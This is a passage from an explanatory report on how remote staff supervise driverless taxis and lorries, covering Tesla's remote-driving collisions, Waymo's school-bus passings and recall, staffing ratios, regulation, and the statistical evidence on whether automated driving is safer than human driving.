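How much privacy the owner loses depends on whom the robot asks. If the question is only which bowl to use, the owner can answer it, and no stranger has to see inside the house. If the robot needs a remote operator's help to fold a shirt, the operator may see into the bedroom, and the owner may prefer to leave the shirt unfolded. A household robot that weighs the drawbacks of asking for help would therefore have to count this loss of privacy as well as the time the help takes.

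## Supervising vehicles from a distance

Driverless taxis and lorries, like 1X's household robot, get help from company employees who may be in another state or on another continent. Most of them respond to requests for help from the vehicle's software, which does the driving, but a few can drive the vehicle themselves over a network link. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent in early 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who had asked how they use remote staff.

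### A remote-assistance exchange

The companies' systems differ in detail, but a typical exchange runs as follows:

1. The software meets something it cannot confidently interpret, such as cones across part of its lane. It slows down or stops if it needs to.
2. It sends a request with live camera images, and sometimes a plan for getting past.
3. A dispatch system passes the request to a free employee with the right training.
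4. The employee answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The employee returns to the pool and takes the next request, usually from a different vehicle.

Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's letter describes a taxi that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo's taxis sometimes ask for advice even when they could confidently carry on, and they usually resolve the question themselves before an answer arrives.

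Some requests need more than a yes-or-no answer. Motional's letter gives the example of a robotaxi stuck in a congested pickup area, for which a remote agent might propose two consecutive lane changes to reach a clear lane. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays where it is until field staff reach it. Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of collisions. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

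A remote assistant's job is easier than a safety driver's in one respect, because the assistant waits for requests instead of watching for a rare event. The decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured should therefore affect assistants less. But a safety driver has seen the last few minutes of the trip, while a remote assistant starts each request with no knowledge of the street and has to work out the situation from camera images within seconds.

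### Driving over a network link

Delays in the link matter much more when a person drives the vehicle remotely, because both the images sent to the driver and the commands sent back arrive late. If each transmission takes 0.2 seconds, the car responds to an event in front of it after at least 0.4 seconds plus the driver's reaction time.

The distance covered is the speed multiplied by the delay. At 10 mph a car travels 14.7 feet per second, so it covers 5.9 feet (1.8 metres) in 0.4 seconds. The last column below adds one second for the driver to react.

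| Speed (mph) | Distance in 0.4 seconds (feet) | Distance in 1.4 seconds (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 17.6 | 61.6 |

The same delay matters less in remote assistance, because the software can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for anyone.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive cars remotely on public roads. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for when other commands, such as moving the car a short way forwards or backwards, have failed. An operator can take over only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla reasonably argues that a stranded car may be blocking traffic, and that driving it away remotely is quicker than sending someone to collect it.

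Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. A US employee uses the tool to prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

### Tesla's remote-driving collisions

NHTSA learns of collisions like these through its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the company's crash descriptions. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the unredacted versions revealed two collisions under remote control, both with a safety monitor on board. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded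 in the US during remote control*, which relays later reporting by Electrek, brings the total to five.

| Date and place | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 |
| January 2026, Austin | The monitor wanted help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 |
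| May 2026, Houston | The car was stuck in a dead-end road | A hidden tree stump | 2 |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was in an alley between a pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | 1 |

Electrek remarked that every remote intervention in the crash reports had ended in a collision, which was bound to be true because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Five collisions would be a terrible record if Tesla's staff had taken over 50 times and a good one if they had done so 50,000 times, but Tesla does not disclose how often they take over.

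Network delay probably does not explain the slowest collisions, because a car at 1 mph moves only 7 inches in 0.4 seconds. It seems more likely that the operators misjudged a gap or could not see the obstacle, as Tesla's account of the stump suggests. They were also attempting manoeuvres that the software had already failed to complete, so their task was harder than ordinary driving at the same speed. A low speed limit reduces the damage from such mistakes but does not make them less likely.

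Remote driving also creates a security risk, because someone who broke into the system might be able to steer the car. Tesla encrypts the link and requires operators to prove their identity with a hardware device. Aurora's lorries accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder could send them only bad guidance.

### The school bus in Austin

Bad advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre, as it did in Austin. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction with no barrier between them, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

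According to the NTSB, the empty Waymo taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars passed the bus on the bus's side of the road, and a fourth passed on the taxi's side before the remote agent wrongly answered "No" to the question about the bus's signals. The taxi then passed the bus, and the car behind followed it.

The software was right to ask for help, but it would have broken no law by waiting until the bus folded its stop arms back. Its check on bad advice did not catch the agent's mistake. Waymo says its cars refuse a suggested path if conditions make it unsafe, but the agent had instead wrongly reported that the bus had no active signals. Once the software accepted this, it presumably treated the open lane beside the bus as safe. A check for obstacles cannot replace the legal duty to stop, because sensors detect a child who is already in the road,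 while the law makes drivers stop for a child who might step out a few seconds later.

Why the agent answered "No" is still unclear, but the design of the job may have contributed. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification until they have retrained. Retraining addresses only that agent, and another could make the same mistake if the images were poor or the prompt encouraged a hasty reply.

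A wrong "No" from an agent is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the taxi may drive into the path of a child rather than wait for a bus that is not loading and annoy some drivers behind it. A safer design would require more evidence for "No" than for "Yes", for example by asking a second agent or by keeping the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended arm. This would cause some needless waits, but they seem acceptable at a school bus.

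### The software fault and the recall

Waymo attributed the earlier passings to a fault in software designed to keep its cars from holding up buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation to regulators: the software could mistakenly identify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and then drive it on to clear the road.

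Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo taxis passed stopped school buses in the first months of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the taxi was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six more cases in Atlanta between May and 11 November, none of which caused injuries.

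The fault may not explain every case. The recall covers software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025, but the district's count implies that the first Atlanta passing happened in May, before that release.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November, so the recall of 3,067 vehicles it filed on 10 December took none off the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, saying the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses.

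That claim soon looked doubtful. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district had recorded at least five school-bus passings after Waymo told it about a fix. Wilkins, in *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, cites at least one after 17 November. The case involving the remote agent followed in January.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

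Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. A citation also requires someone to record the passing and police to act on it, so the absence of citations does not prove that the cars always stopped. NHTSA will have to separate the causes, because correcting the software's tendency to make way for buses would not have prevented the passing on 12 January, when the taxi stopped and received a wrong answer to its query. Preventing that kind of error requires changes to the questions, the images or the way the software uses the answers.

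Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people on average. But unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in shared software can repeat across thousands of cars.

### What seven companies told the Senate

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the answers from the seven companies. None would disclose how often its vehicles need help. The table below shows what they disclosed about one-way network delay and where their remote staff work. A dash marks a figure the report does not give.

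| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst delay (milliseconds) | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – | Texas and Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 | – | United States |
| Tesla | – | – | Texas and California |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | – | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines |
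| Zoox | – | 333 | United States |

The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but says nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Its concern about delay therefore applies most strongly to Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figures for delay.

For Waymo, the extra tenth of a second from the Philippines matters little compared with the several seconds an agent takes to look and answer. Waymo also argued that the network route matters more than physical distance, because its US centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. According to Markey's report, the overseas figure undermines this argument. The two claims are compatible, because a connection across the Pacific can be slower even if distance makes no difference within the United States.

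About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence rather than a US one. Waymo says it trains them on local road rules, tests their English and gives the most complex work to a US team. Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro and Tesla require a US licence. Motional does too, with exceptions for a few people whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. A licence shows that an assistant has passed a test on the rules of the road, which is relevant when they have to answer questions about school buses, for example.

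Markey's report raises two possible explanations for the agent's mistake in the Austin case. The agent may not have had a US licence, or a slow connection may have given them outdated information. Neither looks likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the taxi and the bus were both stationary, so an image a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. One mistake by a US-based agent does not show that overseas agents are equally reliable. Comparing them would require Waymo to publish error rates for each centre.

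The companies withheld the number of requests because they consider it a trade secret. May Mobility added that companies' figures would not be comparable. This second reason is partly convincing. A cautious car that requests confirmation will make more requests than a reckless one that proceeds without it, so a low number is not always good. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. This shows that its software improved at handling such obstacles, but not whether its vehicles now request help less often overall.

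A regulator could make request figures comparable by defining what counts as a request. It would also need to know how often people answer wrongly and what the vehicles do next. Markey (2026), in a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, wrote that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may provide useful redundancy, but he argued mainly that outsiders have no way to check their safety.

According to the letters, Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's work for 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Tesla's spend about 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. None of the companies published error rates by hour of shift, so it is hard to say whether the longest shifts are too long.

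### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Remote assistance saves labour only if each employee can support several vehicles. In work on robot teams in the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called the number of machines per person fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on it:

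- vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each taxi needs one minute of help after every 60 minutes of driving, an operator can in principle support 60 / 1 + 1 = 61 taxis. The added 1 is the taxi the operator is currently helping. If each taxi needs a minute of help after every 5 minutes of driving, the number falls to 5 / 1 + 1 = 6.

| Minutes between requests | Taxis per operator, with one-minute interactions | Operators needed for 1,000 taxis |
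|---|---|---|
| 60 | 61 | 17 |
| 30 | 31 | 33 |
| 15 | 16 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 167 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that requests never overlap. In practice, two taxis sometimes need an operator at once, and one has to wait. Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each taxi waits one minute on average, the limit falls from 61 to 60 / 2 + 1 = 31.

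Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000, or roughly 43 vehicles each. If each exchange takes 30 seconds, the assistants could handle at most one request per vehicle about every 21 minutes. Vehicles in use could make requests more often than that, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging. This calculation estimates the staff's capacity, not how often the taxis request help.

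### The San Francisco power failure

The time between requests depends partly on what is happening in the city, although the formula treats it as a property of the vehicle. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power failure that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark over a large area, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in the street, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

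Waymo said a few days later that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

The table above shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 taxis on the road, each asking for help once an hour, and employs the minimum of 17 operators. Then the lights fail and each taxi needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. The company would now need 167 operators, but its 17 can answer only 17 requests a minute. Once the queue has built up, each taxi gets an answer about every 59 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving, 1 getting help and 53 waiting.

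Waymo's real queue was presumably shorter, since its software settles many questions without a reply from staff, and staff elsewhere could take requests. But the example shows why an average day is a poor basis for staffing. Independent problems on different streets tend to even out across a large fleet, whereas a power failure gives every taxi the same problem at the same time. Stopping also becomes less safe when many taxis do it at once, because dozens waiting at junctions can block a fire engine.

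Keeping ten times as many operators on standby would be expensive for an event that may happen once in several years. Waymo said it would instead give its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Removing the requests takes away a human check. The effect on safety depends on how often people corrected the software and how often they delayed it or, as in Austin, misled it. Waymo has the records to work this out but has not published them. A company could also keep the requests on ordinary days and have its cars stop sending them when the queue grows long. The cars would then have the least supervision on the most unusual days, so the company would first need to show that the software could manage without human help.

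### Rules for remote staff

Governments have taken different approaches to regulating this work. The table gives the position in late 2026.

| Place | Status | Main provisions for remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Level 4 law since 2021; five-year trial of remote driving since December 2025 | A qualified technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres |
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024; the government aims to implement it fully in late 2027 | A licensed company must oversee journeys that have no responsible person on board |
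| California | In force, with additions from July 2026 | Companies need trained remote staff and a voice link between emergency crews and a remote person |
| United States, federal | Performance standards under development | Nothing specific to remote assistance |

German law comes closest to describing an actual exchange between vehicle and supervisor. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must reach a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle must refuse any instruction that would endanger people. The supervisor does not have to watch it continuously. An ordinance of 2022 added that the supervisor needs a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. American companies require much less, though it is unclear how an engineering degree would help a supervisor recognise the signals on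 a school bus.

The British Act puts the main duty on the company operating the service and leaves the details to later regulations. It contains little on remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on legal reform, had recommended in 2023 that the government ban remote driving from abroad, partly because British police could not easily act against a driver in another country.

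California regulates remote staff through its permits for driverless vehicles. According to Nuro's letter, the state's motor vehicle department reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, emergency services can tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes. This could have helped in San Francisco if the stranded cars could still move.

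According to Streetsblog USA, the federal regulator NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles. An opinion article on the site argues that the standards should specify what a remote helper may authorise, how companies record each authorisation and how quickly they can withdraw the helper's authority. These requirements would be useful, but a log of the Austin exchange would only have documented the mistake. A test in which people sometimes give the vehicle false answers would reveal more, because it would show which mistakes the software can catch.

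None of the four appears to set a fixed number of vehicles per operator. Such a ratio would be easy to enforce, but a number that is safe on an ordinary Saturday could be far too high during a power failure. Regulators could instead require companies to show, in simulation or on a closed course, what their fleets do when hundreds of vehicles request help at once and no operator responds.

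## Measuring whether supervised automation is safer

Ford says that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and Waymo says that its cars stop for school buses more reliably than people do. Testing such claims requires a suitable comparison. For a Level 2 car, that means comparing how often people crash while using the system, including when their attention lapses, with how often the same people crash in similar cars on similar roads without it. Nobody can drive the same trip both with and without the system, so every study uses a substitute for this comparison, and most disputes about safety are about how good the substitute is.

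Crashes per mile can mislead even when every number is accurate. Suppose people crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles elsewhere, and an automated system changes neither rate. Its owners drive 90% of their automated miles on motorways but only 30% of their manual miles. The automated miles then contain one crash every 3.1 million miles and the manual miles one every 1.3 million. The system appears to cut the crash rate by more than half, but the difference comes entirely from the mix of roads.

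### Tesla's miles per collision

Tesla publishes the best-known figures. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), the company counted 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion North American miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged, or one every 5.1 million miles. Major collisions are roughly those severe enough to set off an airbag. Tesla put the US average at one every 699,000 miles, which makes FSD look seven times safer.

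The US average includes many old cars. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the figures, the engineer Koopman points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old and that many lack effective safety features found on new ones. One such feature, automatic emergency braking, can prevent a crash whether a person or the software is steering, so comparing new Teslas with old cars attributes some of the braking's benefit to FSD.

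Vehicle age does not explain the whole gap. Tesla also reports on its cars without active safety features, which Koopman says are models from before 2014. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision every 855,000 miles for these cars when driven by hand, compared with one every 660,000 miles for the whole country. Despite their age and the lack of automation, they have 23% fewer major collisions per mile than average. The reason must lie in their owners, the roads they use or the way Tesla calculates the average, and any of these could also make FSD look safer than it is.

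Tesla calculates the U.S. average by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. This count includes some crashes that set off no airbag, which makes human drivers look worse, but it omits the many crashes never reported to police, which makes them look better. Tesla acknowledges that such limitations could make the average too high or too low.

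Autopilot's apparent safety advantage shrinks with a closer comparison. Tesla claimed 6.36 million miles per crash with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, nine times the national figure of 702,000 that Hareyan reports. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* gives 993,000 miles per crash for driving without Autopilot, which reduces the ratio to 6.4. Drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, so road type could account for much of the remaining difference.

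Tesla makes a better case when it compares FSD with manual driving in its own cars, because the same equipment records both. Tesla's *Article 39* dossier, which supports its request for exemptions from European rules, separates the results by road type. The highway figure below comes from EVWire's summary of the dossier.

| Road type | Fewer major collisions than manual Teslas with active safety | Fewer than manual Teslas without it |
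|---|---|---|
| Highway | 45% | – |
| Arterial road | 69% | 90% |
| Urban collector road | 50% | 74% |
| Local street | 40% | 71% |

FSD now looks 1.7 to 3.2 times safer than driving a Tesla by hand with active safety features, depending on the road. That is still a large difference. To explain away a 50% reduction in risk, owners would have to use FSD in conditions half as dangerous as when they drive by hand on the same type of road.

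This is possible, because owners choose when to use FSD. Tesla says it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving, and that readers should not treat the results as "causal estimates". An owner who switches FSD off for a snowstorm or confusing roadworks adds some of the riskiest miles to the manual total. The manual total presumably also includes miles driven by many owners who never use FSD and may drive differently from those who do.

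The dossier also reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD. Software that keeps a steady distance should trigger emergency braking less often, but this measure misses crashes in which the car never brakes, such as the Ford's in San Antonio.

Tesla could settle much of this by offering free months of FSD to randomly chosen owners and comparing their crashes with those of owners who received no offer. Random selection would balance the drivers, cars and roads in the two groups. The comparison would count all crashes, whether or not the system was on, so it would include those that follow a badly timed handover.

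### The BMW and Nissan studies

Without such an experiment, independent researchers compare similar cars with and without partial automation. IIHS (2024) describes two studies of Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. The first, by IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), used insurance claims.

HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further benefit. BMWs and Minis with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

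Insurance claims include many low-speed collisions, which could hide a benefit of partial automation on fast roads. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She looked only at the kinds that partial automation might prevent, where a car hits the one ahead or leaves its lane.

ProPILOT Assist initially seemed to reduce crashes. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. The reduction was 54% with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% with ProPILOT Assist. Cars with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes, although lane departure prevention alone had no significant effect.

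Drivers mostly use partial automation on motorways and similar roads, and below 37 mph ProPILOT Assist centres the car in its lane only when it is following another vehicle. If partial automation prevents crashes, the cars that have it should therefore show a bigger advantage on motorways and similar roads than on slower ones. Cicchino found the same advantage on both, which suggests that something else about the cars or their drivers produced it.

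Headlights may partly explain the differences, which were greatest in the dark. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have headlights that IIHS rated acceptable rather than poor. Other IIHS research links acceptable headlights to about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night.

For BMW, Cicchino could examine only lane departures, because the cars with partial automation also had better front crash prevention. She found no significant effect on either type of road.

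Neither study had data on whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. If drivers used a system for 10% of their miles and it halved their crashes during those miles, their total crashes would fall by only 5%, which a study could easily miss. The cars studied are also old, and newer systems may do better. The findings therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, but they don't support selling these systems as safety equipment. Cicchino's check would not work for FSD, because people use FSD on every type of road.

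### The study of driverless Waymo cars

The evidence for driverless cars is stronger. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas. The hard part was to count the same kinds of crash on both sides. At the time, companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that around half of all crashes go unreported. The researchers proceeded as follows:

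1. They took 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents.
2. They excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching the car. Two more had unusable descriptions, which left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
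4. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.
5. They divided the 64 by Waymo's published driverless mileage, about 50 million miles, and did the same with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. They left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
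|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Austin's result means little because it rests on two crashes. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human drivers crash most often, but this hardly affects the overall reduction. At the human crash rates for the places where Waymo drove, its mileage would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

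Other differences are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. The human figures also include old cars and drunk drivers, as Tesla's US average does. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but in 31 of its 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt.

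Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and 16% of those they did not. Their judgements may have made Waymo look worse than it should, since people fail to report many crashes that a reasonable person would.

These problems do not look large enough to account for all of a two-thirds reduction, though the result applies only to Waymo's cars in these places up to 2024. A crash rate also leaves out dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

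### Does removing the driver make the car safer?

Comparing the two sets of IIHS results can't show that the human supervisor was the problem, because the cars differed in almost every other way. Waymo's taxis had expensive sensors and help from remote staff, and they drove on city streets. The BMWs and Nissans had much simpler systems, and a Rogue with ProPILOT Assist would crash within minutes without a driver. People used these systems mainly on motorways, which the Waymo study excluded.

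The comparison groups also differ. Cicchino compared Rogues that had ProPILOT Assist with Rogues that had emergency braking but not ProPILOT Assist, which is a demanding standard. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with everyone on the road.

A fairer test would compare the same software with and without a supervisor. Waymo has operated both ways, and 25 of its 89 reportable crashes happened under supervision. But it publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the supervised crash rate. Even with the supervised mileage, the comparison would be biased if Waymo put safety drivers in the cars it trusted least, such as those running new software or entering a new city.

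### What disengagements and crash reports leave out

People often judge test programmes by their disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. California has collected these counts from companies that test automated vehicles, along with their mileage. A low count may mean that the software is good, that the company tests on easy roads, or that its operators are slow to step in. A careful operator raises the count by taking over when nothing would have gone wrong.

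The count also omits interventions that should have happened but didn't, as in San Antonio, where the driver never took over. The operator in Tempe took over 0.02 seconds before impact, which would count as one disengagement, the same as a timely takeover. California's counts cover test vehicles, not the Level 2 cars that customers drive.

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers customers' cars. It requires a manufacturer to report a crash if its Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user was involved, an airbag went off, or a vehicle was towed. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. According to the NTSB, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when investigators contacted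 the company. Ford's cars send it data over the air, but the data don't show whether an airbag has gone off.

Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the national total, and Ford reported 35. Nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each, although more than half of new cars from major manufacturers are available with Level 2 features. Tesla's cars alert the company automatically, and 83% of its reports began that way. Its high total therefore partly reflects better detection, and a manufacturer that detected fewer of its crashes would look safer. The order also doesn't require manufacturers to report mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports.

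Even when a crash is reported, important data may be missing. The BlueCruise module failed to record the San Antonio crash and kept only 2 seconds of data from before the one in Philadelphia. Without Ford's help, the police could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either car. US rules do not require cars to record this information, whereas the European Union has required new models since 2022 to record the state of their safety systems. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require that cars record this information and automatically notify the manufacturer.

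For driverless cars, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April to require monthly mileage reports by location, keep one up-to-date record per crash, and stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. It also wants reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance, which the current database does not do. NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage in June 2025, which should remove many trivial incidents from the data.

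### How many miles without a death

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be no safer than people. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−rN). To be 95% confident that a fleet is doing no worse than people, this chance must fall to 5% at the human rate:

- e^(−rN) = 0.05
- rN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3
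- N ≈ 3 / r

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death. The US rate has since fallen a little. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but the first-quarter rate is usually among the lowest of the year. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

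| Human rate used | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1.20 | 250 million |
| United States, 2025 | 1.10 | 273 million |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 1.12 | 268 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |

At the 2025 death rate, a single death raises the required distance from 273 million miles to about 431 million. Even a system that halved the death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, and one that cut the rate by 90% would have a 74% chance.

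Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. At the rate at which human drivers in those areas were involved in fatal crashes, 1.1 would be expected, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Tesla's European dossier mentions 793,000 miles of engineering tests without a collision caused by FSD. Even by Tesla's own figure, the average American driver would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without a major collision.

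Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles with FSD, so the main obstacle to measuring Level 2 safety is the lack of a fair comparison. Driverless fleets still have trouble accumulating enough miles. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each covering 100 miles a day, would need two and a half years to reach 273 million miles. The company would update the software many times in that period, and each update would make the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current cars.

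## Who is held responsible after a crash

After a crash in which a person and an automated system both failed, prosecutors, jurors and the public may blame the person, the company or both. Their choice affects later crashes, because a company has less reason to design for inattentive customers if it expects them to take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. She took the name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the person takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker's reputation. This can happen by accident or intentionally, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

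Aviation shows how people come to be blamed when automated systems fail. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that US regulations still make pilots responsible for a modern aircraft, although software controls it for most of a flight. After an accident, a pilot's mistake is easier to describe than a series of design decisions from years before, so news coverage tends to focus on the pilot. Elish discusses the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

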